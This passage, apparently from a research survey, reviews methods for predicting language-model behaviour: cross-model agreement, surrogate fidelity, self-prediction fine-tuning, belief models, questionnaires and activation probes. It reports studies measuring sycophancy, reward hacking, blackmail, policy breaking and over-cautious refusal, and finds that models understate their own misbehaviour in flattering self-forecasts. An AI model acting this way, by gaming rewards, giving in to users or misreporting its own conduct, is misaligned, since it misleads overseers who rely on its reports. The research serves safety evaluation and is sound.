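| 90% accurate, overlapping errors | 87 | 6 | 7 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 50% accurate, overlapping errors | 41 | 18 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The first and third pairs have the same observed overlap, but only the third shares more errors than chance would produce. In the second pair, the target is wrong on seven of the ten questions that the other model gets wrong, compared with one of ten in the first pair.

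Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match, which makes it too generous for someone forecasting the target's choice. Goel and colleagues' own measure, *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), compares the options the models choose. It has the same form as $k$, but with

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o), \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

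where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities the two models give to option $o$ of question $x$, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are their average probabilities for the correct option, and $m$ is the number of options. If only the chosen answers are known, each gets a probability of 1. For the second pair in the table, CAPA is 0.68 if the models pick the same wrong option on all seven shared errors and 0.30 if they never do. Their agreement rate is 94% in the first case and 87% in the second, so only in the first case does the other model beat an answer key.

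Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, which should make strong models better predictors of one another. But the overlap also biases a model judging whether another model is right, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as its target will tend to approve them. Acting as a judge, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

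Questions of opinion have no correct answer for models to converge on. In *Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations*, Ho asked nine models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, whether they would say things such as "Risks are worth taking". The highest correlation between any two models was 0.76, for two sizes of the same model. The target's own answers to similar statements usually predicted its behaviour better than other models' answers did. This remained true for all but one model when Ho excluded the most similar statements. Predicting from the target's own answers failed when Ho put "Hitler mode:" before each question, because the stored answers came from ordinary prompts. Predictions from other models worsened less, because most models' answers became more alike in this mode.

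A forecaster can also average the behaviour of several other models, as Blandfort and Pawar do.

### When an open model can stand in for a closed one

Researchers often study a model whose weights they can download and hope their findings apply to a commercial model they can't inspect. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such a stand-in, or surrogate, matches its target. It compares eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

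For each question, the researchers computed the log-odds, $\ln(P(\text{yes})/P(\text{no}))$. *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds. *Attribution fidelity* is the squared correlation between the changes in the two models' log-odds from deleting one sentence of the prompt. For example, if deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41, a change of 1.79. A surrogate with high attribution fidelity relies on the same sentences as the target.

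| Median over pairs of models | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Open model standing in for a closed one | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| All pairs, questions whose answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| All pairs, questions whose answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |

The last two rows show the same problem as the two 90% models. Good models all give high log-odds when the answer is yes and low ones when it is no, which raises the correlation between models over the whole set. Among questions with the same correct answer, prediction fidelity falls to about the level of attribution fidelity.

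Prediction fidelity depends heavily on the choice of surrogate, and ranged from 0.097 to 0.845 between open and closed models. Coming from the same family did not guarantee a good match. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, was a poor surrogate even for larger Qwen models. Median attribution fidelity dropped to 0.168 when the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences.

A surrogate's behaviour can sometimes show when its predictions are reliable. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen named the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap rule and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help to identify the prompts where its guesses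 were reliable.

These measures have two limits for forecasting. A squared correlation ignores scale, so a surrogate can score a perfect 1 and still give the wrong probabilities. Correcting the scale requires some of the target's own outputs. The method also requires the target's token probabilities, and Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers do not release these probabilities.

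### Showing the predictor an example

A capable model can learn a surprising amount from one example of the target's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviours in ordinary conversations and tested what caused them by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function that returns random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

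The predictor reads one original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Across 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 and GPT-5.5 had 0.819. An edit counts as a change if it moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it moves the rate by at most 15. The test excludes edits that fall in between, as well as cases with vague or unstable causes. Without the filters for vague and unstable causes, the scores were a few points lower.

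### *Looking Inward*: two predictors with the same records

Fine-tuning gives a predictor far more information about the target. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used it to test whether a model can predict itself better than another model can when both are trained on the same records of its behaviour. The predictor sees a prompt and forecasts a property of the target's answer. For example, it might be asked for the second character of the target's continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", which is "u" if the target continues with "Fuji". Other properties include whether a number is even and whether a choice favours wealth. The researchers asked about properties because a model asked for its whole answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and answer the prompt directly.

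The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama 70B on about 30,000 questions about its own answers. This slightly changes how it behaves, so record the answers of the tuned model.
2. Fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions, using the tuned Llama's answers.
3. Test both at predicting the tuned Llama on six datasets that were not in the training data, without letting them reason in writing first.

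They then swapped the roles and repeated the procedure with other pairs.

| Target | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama but predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did. A difference in general ability can't explain this result, because each model was better at predicting its own behaviour than the other model was. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

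Binder and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer to that type of question, and they count any predictor that doesn't beat it as a failure. Before training, the models did about as well as the baseline, and GPT-4o predicted itself with 32.6% accuracy. But the untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and each refusal counted as an error, so part of GPT-4o's rise to 49.4% may come from learning to answer at all. Even after training, GPT-4o did not beat the baseline on some properties, such as the third word of its response.

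The self-predictors also forecast probabilities more accurately. In one task, the target had to name the next animal in a list, and the predictors forecast the probability of each possible second character of its answer. Llama's forecasts about itself were off by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 21.3 for the model trained to predict Llama. The training data contained only the most likely answers, so neither predictor could have learned these probabilities directly from it.

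Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by computing the answer it would give and then working out the property. This would explain why the method failed on long outputs. Models could not predict the name of a story's main character or the sentiment of a film review better than the baseline, perhaps because they can't compute that much text internally before forecasting.

The advantage also disappeared on a more practical question, whether the target will change its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, given enough records of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama with 76.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%.

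### What later studies confirmed and disputed

Some later work supports a self-advantage. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what individual patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represent. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, Qwen3 8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 74.1 at best. But Llama 3 8B, an older model from the same family, scored 77.0. The advantage therefore seems to come from being built like the target rather than from being the target. This task also favours similar models because the predictor receives the target's activations as input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence from behaviour alone. Outside predictors predicted a model's behaviour better when given the model's explanations of its own answers than when given another model's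 explanations, even when the other model was stronger.

Other studies found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* recounts that models' judgements of whether sentences are grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI (2025)* describes a test in which a model writes a sentence and then estimates its own temperature setting, while a second model estimates it from the same prompt and sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback (2026)* reports that the first model was no more accurate than the second.

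Karvonen and colleagues pose the most direct challenge, having run Binder and colleagues' comparison on their own prompt edits. They trained both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples about one of the two models, then repeated this with the other as the target. Both times, the other model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself. Li and colleagues had found a self-advantage with the same two models in a narrower test, predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ. They suggest that the self-advantage may be fragile, or that on a broader range of behaviours both models need more data to learn the target's general behaviour before inside information can help.

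Researchers also dispute what a self-advantage would mean. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in two models' training data could produce one without any introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that the model in *Looking Inward* has information the other model lacks, but argues that simulating an answer doesn't require a model to monitor its own internal states. The dispute matters for claims about self-awareness, but an accurate simulation is useful for forecasting whether or not it counts as introspection.

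The target predicted itself better than an outside model did on details of short answers, such as a character or a word. These details depend on the exact answer, and running the target once would reveal them anyway. For broader tendencies, such as giving way to a user or reacting to a changed prompt, an outside model trained on the target's records did as well as the target in two of the three comparisons.

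### How much data, and how large a predictor

Adding training examples eventually stops improving a predictor's accuracy. In a separate test of training set size, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples when predicting Llama, and at about 36.2% with 20,000 when predicting GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate at predicting itself, at 49.6%. These plateaus apply to one kind of task, and a predictor of more varied behaviour may need more examples.

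Fine-tuning can make up for a large difference in size. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, all four trained 8B predictors, two of them cross-predictors, came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. The targets were also 8B models, so this doesn't show that a small model could predict a frontier one. *RPRA (2026)* tested how well models with 0.9 to 8 billion parameters could forecast the score a judge model would give their answers. Fine-tuned versions did at least as well as versions that had a long report card of past results in the prompt, and they didn't have to process that extra text each time.

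A capable model with a good example in its prompt is the obvious starting point for a user with few records. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the user has thousands of records and expects to make many forecasts about the same version of the target.

### When the target changes

When an update makes a cross-predictor's training records out of date, the predictor's accuracy can fall by no more than the share of the target's choices that changed. Suppose a predictor has 80% accuracy on a target's yes-or-no choices, and the new version changes 15% of those choices. The predictor's accuracy on the new version must be between 65% and 95%. If the changes are unrelated to its errors, its accuracy will be 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71%. A user can estimate the share of changed choices by running a sample of the old prompts through the new version, which also provides fresh records for retraining.

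When a model trained to predict itself is updated, its predictions may partly adjust without further training in self-prediction, because the update changes the predictor along with the target. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behaviour. Where its answers then changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The adjustment was far from complete, and larger amounts of this training made the model lose its ability to predict itself.

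Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict, as Blandfort and Pawar observed. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to state how its answer would change without a hint, using labels from the model as it was before training. A penalty kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones, but some still changed. On multiple-choice questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time, even though every label described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, its behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the old model better than the new one.

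## Predicting how often twelve models misbehave

A developer who wants to add safeguards needs to know in which situations a model misbehaves most often. The easiest way to find out would be to ask the model. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by comparing the models' forecasts of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour. They also scored predictors that did not query the model being predicted, and the best of these did much better than the models' own forecasts.

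### Conditions, rates and frozen tests

The study uses nine tests. In the sycophancy test, the user disputes the model's correct answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects. Each subject is a *condition*, and the *rate* is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. In the reward-hacking test, an exam shows how many points each option earns, and the option worth the most is one the model considers wrong. The rate is how often the model picks that option. Another test has the model act as an airline agent with a 1,300-word policy while a simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. Others measure lying under pressure, demographic bias and blackmail. Accuracy on the MMLU questions is a control that involves no misbehaviour.

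The twelve entries come from nine models. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each appear twice, once with reasoning off and once with a little reasoning, and the other six are small or mid-sized.

Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen prediction methods. They chose each method's prompt wording and other settings using one part of the conditions, then fixed those settings and scored the forecasts once on the held-out rest. For the MMLU tests, they held out 23 of the 57 subjects. They also wrote down thirteen expected results in advance, of which nine held, one held partly and three failed. One failure concerned a method in which another model writes imitation scenarios and the researchers measure how the target model behaves in them. Showing the writing model the real test questions improved the correlation by 0.22 in the first part of the data but changed it by −0.01 on the held-out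 conditions.

### The noise ceiling

The main score is the correlation across a test's conditions, and sampling error in the measured rates keeps even a perfect predictor below 1. Suppose a model's true rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the researchers measure each one on 20 questions. The true rates have a variance of 0.0225, and sampling error adds about 0.0094. The *reliability* of the measurements is the share of their variance that is real, and the noise ceiling is its square root:

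$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0225}{0.0319}} \approx 0.84$$

With only five questions per subject, the ceiling would be 0.61.

Nobody knows the true rates, so Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by simulation. They treat the measured rates as true, generate 300 pairs of simulated results, and use the average correlation within the pairs as the reliability. Measured rates are more spread out than true ones, so this method tends to overestimate the ceiling slightly. In the example it would give about 0.88.

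The study excluded any combination of model and test whose reliability was below 0.5 or whose rates didn't vary. This removed 15 of the 108 combinations, nine of them because the model never misbehaved in any test condition. GPT-5.5, for instance, took no harmful action in 480 runs of the blackmail test at either reasoning setting. A forecast of 0% would have been correct, but correlation can't measure a forecast's accuracy when the rates don't vary. The study's averages therefore leave out some of the most predictable behaviour.

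### Self-report against other predictors

The methods differed in how well they predicted Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour on the sycophancy test. When Llama was given only a description of the situation, it forecast a rate of 0% for every subject, which counts as a correlation of zero. When it was given the exact questions and forecast its behaviour on each, the correlation was 0.20. The average rate of the other models, which uses no information about Llama, had a correlation of 0.37.

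The next table gives averages over all tests and models. Error and bias are in percentage points, and the study reports neither for the two methods that use the model's history.

| What the predictor sees | Whose behaviour it forecasts | Correlation | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | Its own | 0.04 | 25 | −19 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 | 27 | −7 |
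| The target's rates in other conditions | Its own | 0.19 | – | – |
| The target's rates in other conditions | The target's (outside analyst) | 0.28 | – | – |
| Exact test items | Its own | 0.24 | 23 | −9 |
| Exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 | 24 | −2 |
| Other models' measured rates | The target's | 0.53 | 18 | −1 |

Seeing the exact items improves predictions. Asking the model about itself works no better than asking the general question, but it isn't clearly worse, because the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within sampling error.

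The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of a model's history than the model itself did. To check whether Sonnet 4 was simply better at interpreting histories, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read the histories of all six. Their forecasts were as accurate for other models (0.25) as for themselves (0.24), so the useful information was in the history, and models had no advantage in interpreting their own.

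The average of other models' forecasts about themselves, made from the exact items, also predicted the target's behaviour better than the target's own forecasts did (0.35 versus 0.24). Much of this advantage probably comes from averaging, which cancels individual errors. A single model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's.

Asking about the model itself, rather than AI agents in general, consistently made the forecasts more flattering. It lowered forecasts made from a description by 15 points on the six tests where a high rate is harmful, and raised them on the accuracy test, where a high rate is good. Explaining what was being measured could make the understatement worse. One Gemini model forecast an average reward-hacking rate of 75% from a vague description, but 0% when told that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points.

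The 0.53 is for the *cross-model baseline*, the average measured rate of the other models in the same condition. This baseline has an advantage over the other methods because it uses results from the very conditions it forecasts, so Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as a standard that self-prediction has to beat. It is practical for a developer who has old results from a costly test, but it can't be used where nobody has tested any model. In that case, the question about AI agents in general is the better substitute for measurement.

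### How much behaviour is specific to one model

The cross-model baseline also shows how much a model could know about itself that isn't true of models in general. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the target's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, the *model-specific share* is

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

A squared correlation is a share of variance, and dividing it by the ceiling corrects for sampling error. The result is the share of reliable variation between conditions that other models' behaviour doesn't explain.

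| Test | Correlation with other models | Model-specific share |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Reward hacking | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Forbidden tools under pressure | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Airline agent hands the customer to a person | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Demographic bias | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Airline agent breaks policy | −0.09 | 0.97 |

Although accuracy has a lower correlation than reward hacking, its share is smaller because its ceiling is lower. The figures imply a ceiling of about 0.85 for accuracy and 0.94 for reward hacking, which is consistent with using 20 questions per subject for accuracy and 60 for reward hacking.

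The share for accuracy is close to zero because models score lower on the same subjects. The measure ignores differences in overall accuracy, so a model that scores 20 points higher than the others in every subject has a correlation of 1 with their average and a share of zero. In the airline test, the tasks that led other models to break the policy did not predict which tasks would lead the target to break it.

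A poor self-forecast therefore means little on the accuracy test, where there is almost nothing model-specific to know. It means more on the airline policy test, where self-report had a correlation of 0.01 and seeing the exact items raised it only to 0.11. However, the "exact items" in agent tests show only how a run begins, and the frozen part of the airline test has just seven conditions, both of which weaken this evidence. Correlations between unrelated lists of seven numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.41, so the 0.97 is also a rough estimate. The share is an upper limit, since a model may have stable habits it cannot report.

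Blandfort and Pawar also measured what each method adds to the cross-model baseline. Self-reports based on a description added nothing detectable. Forecasts based on the exact items had a partial correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, controlling for the baseline, but part of that may come from the models reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

Frontier models' self-reports were not clearly better than those of smaller models, although the margin of error allows for a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also trained Llama 3.3 70B on single answers, using the method of Binder and colleagues. Its accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation of its self-reported rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model computes information about its next answer while it reads the prompt, but that no single prompt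 leads it to compute a rate across many situations.

### Predicting decisions from an inferred belief

A model's statements about the world can predict its decisions much better than its statements about itself predict its conduct. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who has a hidden role), and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast.

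The researchers collected sixteen outputs for each case. Three were judgements of how likely something was, such as that the patient had the disease, and thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Many of the decision prompts stated or implied a probability threshold. One told the model to screen if the probability was at least 20%, another said a missed case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test, and a third offered a bet that would win four points or lose one. All three give a threshold of 20% for someone who maximises the expected result.

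Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen outputs for a case. They call it the model's belief. In the version that covers all three kinds of instruction, the chance of the decision to act, such as screening, is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{act} \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)\big], \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

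where $\tau$ is the threshold in the prompt, $\alpha$ is a general leaning towards or against acting, and $\beta$ is how sharply decisions change around the threshold. Take $\alpha = 0$ and a threshold of 20%. With $\beta = 2$, the model screens 75% of the time when its belief is 0.3 and 16% of the time when it is 0.1. With $\beta = 8$, the figures are 99% and 0.2%, so anyone who knows the belief can predict nearly every decision.

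To forecast a model's decisions about a new patient, the researchers infer $z$ from its three likelihood judgements. They also infer $z$ from the decisions to predict the judgements. They score the forecasts by concordance, which extends AUROC to outcomes with more than two values. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined.

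Predicting more capable models also required less setting-specific information. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two domains and two kinds of instruction, then applied it to the third domain and third kind of instruction. AUROC stayed close to 1 for the strongest models, but forecasts became much less accurate for weaker ones, partly because equivalent instructions led them to different decisions. Many of the weaker models acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the choice as a bet.

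These forecasts have a large advantage over a self-report because they use the target's own answers about the same patient. Some of the decisions follow almost directly from the stated probability. For example, a model that gives a probability of 0.3 and is then told to screen at a threshold of 0.2 only has to follow the instruction. High concordance also doesn't show that the belief is particular to that model, since another model's probabilities for the same patients might predict the decisions nearly as well.

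The belief can also change from run to run. In a separate experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the researchers sampled several passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities depended on which passage preceded them. Evidence from one run usually predicted that run's decisions better than another run's.

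### Questionnaires

Researchers have often given language models personality questionnaires designed for people. When the answers failed to predict behaviour, the questions may have been unsuitable for models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this explanation with 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five reliable factors, including verbosity and guardedness (the tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests).

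Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the human ratings was 0.09. The ratings were noisy, but reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The human ratings also agreed fairly well with those of a panel of language models (0.51), so the models being rated differed in ways that observers could see.

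Guardedness was the clearest failure, because people rated it most reliably and its correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, but the margin of error included zero and self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words (0.12). With only 25 models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation for a single factor.

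More specific questions predict behaviour better in some circumstances. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked eleven models what they intended to do in a particular task, for example whether they would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty about confidence. In separate conversations, it fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models stated similar intentions about sycophancy in both set-ups but behaved differently. Answering the questions had changed what they did next, so the high correlation in a shared conversation doesn't help forecast behaviour in a new one.

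In a fourth task, on implicit bias, stronger stated intentions to avoid bias were associated with more stereotyped answers. The correlation was −0.59 when both were measured in the same conversation and −0.66 when they were measured in separate ones. A forecaster who knew this from past results could still use the stated intentions by predicting the opposite behaviour.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) based its behavioural tests on the questionnaire's own statements, but across 25 models and four traits, self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly. Part of the mismatch may be reasonable, since a model that generally favours considering the other person's view might advise against doing so when that view is harmful.

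A model's stated preferences can be consistent without predicting its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to each of seven models' choices between pairs, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices of the same kind. As its title indicates, these preferences did not carry over to behaviour in the same way. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), forecasts based on preferences measured outside a game were wrong about the results of its final round, most consistently about the model's own payoff.

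### Do the results conflict?

The three main studies compare predictions across different things, and a model could fit all of their findings at once.

| Study | What the forecasts have to tell apart | Evidence from the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Cases, such as patients | Other answers about the same case | Strong for capable models |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Conditions, such as school subjects | Forecasts of its own rates | Weak |
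| Contreras | Models | Answers about its general habits | Close to zero |

Suppose a model screens exactly those patients whose risk it puts above the threshold, so that its probabilities predict its decisions almost perfectly. The same model could still claim that it never gives in to users, although it often does on law questions and seldom on mathematics. It could also describe itself as less cautious than other models when it is more cautious. Estimating a patient's risk doesn't require knowing how the model itself behaves.

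The kind of behaviour differs too. No answer about how a model screens patients would make it look bad, whereas most of Blandfort and Pawar's tests cover conduct that developers train models to avoid. This can't be the whole explanation, because self-report also failed on the accuracy test (0.06), where there is little reason to expect models to deny ability.

The honesty result of Kocielnik and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the others, because there a self-report predicted behaviour in a separate conversation. Their forecasts had to distinguish one model's behaviour under different system prompts and sampling settings, which could have shifted both the stated attitude and the behaviour. Only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks as a whole. Asking the same questions about AI agents in general would show whether the honesty answers reflect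 anything specific to the model.

The kidney-disease cases allow a more direct test. Researchers could ask each model how many of the 500 patients it would screen at each threshold, then compare that forecast with its actual decisions and with its forecast for AI agents in general.

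## Predicting behaviour from internal activations

A model's activations can contain information about whether it will answer correctly that its stated confidence leaves out. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked six models how likely they were to answer each TriviaQA question correctly, and the stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.64. Probes on the same models' activations, taken before the models wrote anything, scored 0.73 to 0.83. Stated confidence is sometimes the better predictor, as on simple arithmetic, where Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.91 and its probe 0.84.

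### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. The list after a given layer is the *activation* at that layer and token. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each list, so it computes about 92,000 of these numbers per token.

A linear probe turns one of these lists into a forecast. In the form that *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives, it is

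$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers record $h$ for many past questions, note whether the model answered each one correctly, and adjust $w$ and $b$ to improve the log score. The target model's own weights don't change.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a simpler version. They average the activations for the questions the model got right ($\mu_{\text{right}}$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{wrong}}$), and measure how far a new activation lies along the line between the two averages:

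$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for right answers and (1, 5) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (3, −4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new question with activation (3, 2) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, −1), so its score is (1.5 + 4)/5 = 1.1, which is positive, so the question looks more like those the model got right.

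A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly by chance, so researchers have to judge it only by its results on new questions. They also have to choose which layer to probe without looking at those results.

### Before, during and after the answer

A probe applied after the question and before any output gives every attempt at that question the same forecast, so its within-task AUROC is always 0.5. This is because the model has not yet sampled any tokens, so the activation is the same on every run, apart from rounding differences.

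*Partway through the reasoning*, the activation also depends on the tokens the model has sampled so far, so a probe can distinguish one run from another while there is still time to stop the run. *After the answer*, a probe can use the most information, but it is too late to save the compute used to answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares several of these positions, including the end of the question and the first token after the answer, on 7,227 TriviaQA trials in which the model could revise its answer.

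### Forecasting correctness from the question alone

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question at temperature 1, marked each answer right or wrong, and used the log score to train an extra output called a value head. If 21 of the 30 answers were right, the best forecast for that question was 0.7. The team also tried training the model to state its confidence in words, in steps of 10%, but saw no major gains in early experiments and kept the value head. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out that other researchers could not replicate the work directly because the models were proprietary and the team released no code.

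Later studies used models with downloadable weights. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that training probes on 160 trivia questions gave a robust result, and that 2,560 questions worked as well as 48,540. Besides cities and arithmetic, they tested the trivia-trained probes on two other kinds of factual question. For the birth years of notable people, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.83 and assessors using text embeddings scored 0.58 to 0.72. For Olympic gold medals, the probes scored 0.59 to 0.77 and the assessors 0.57 to 0.64, and the probe scored higher for five of the six models.

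The direction a probe learns depends on its training questions, however. Most of the directions from probes trained on the narrower datasets were nearly at right angles to one another. A probe trained only on medals, for example, may pick up cues about medals rather than a general signal of correctness. The trivia direction also seems to track something like confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" despite instructions to answer, and the probe gave those questions even lower scores than questions they answered incorrectly.

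Probes trained on trivia transferred poorly to school maths problems, where they were close to chance, but probes trained on maths can do better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on maths results and tested them on new maths problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a text-only baseline that weights each word by how often it appears in the question and how rare it is elsewhere. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the length of the question predicted results better (0.73) than the linear probe did (0.68).

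On code, text-only baselines are much stronger. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, of which Qwen3-4B solved 40% at the first attempt. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model would solve a task with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, and the probe still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that length could predict linearly. But length is a weak control compared with wording. On tasks from the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues' word-based baseline scored 0.83 to 0.86 for three small models, while probes on those models scored 0.81 to 0.91. A baseline that used only the wording of the tasks might therefore match much of the performance of Di Cicco's probe.

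Longer reasoning made success harder to forecast. GPT-OSS-20B has three reasoning settings, and from the lowest to the highest, the probe's AUROC on maths fell from 0.78 to 0.64 while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network recovered part of the loss, raising the AUROC at the highest setting to 0.76. When the probe ranked competition problems by the model's success rate, its rank correlation also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40, and the word-based baseline's fell from 0.42 to 0.25. Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in the activations, but part of it may come from the measurements. They estimated each success rate from only five answers, and when a model solves most problems every time, the differences between those estimates are mostly due to chance.

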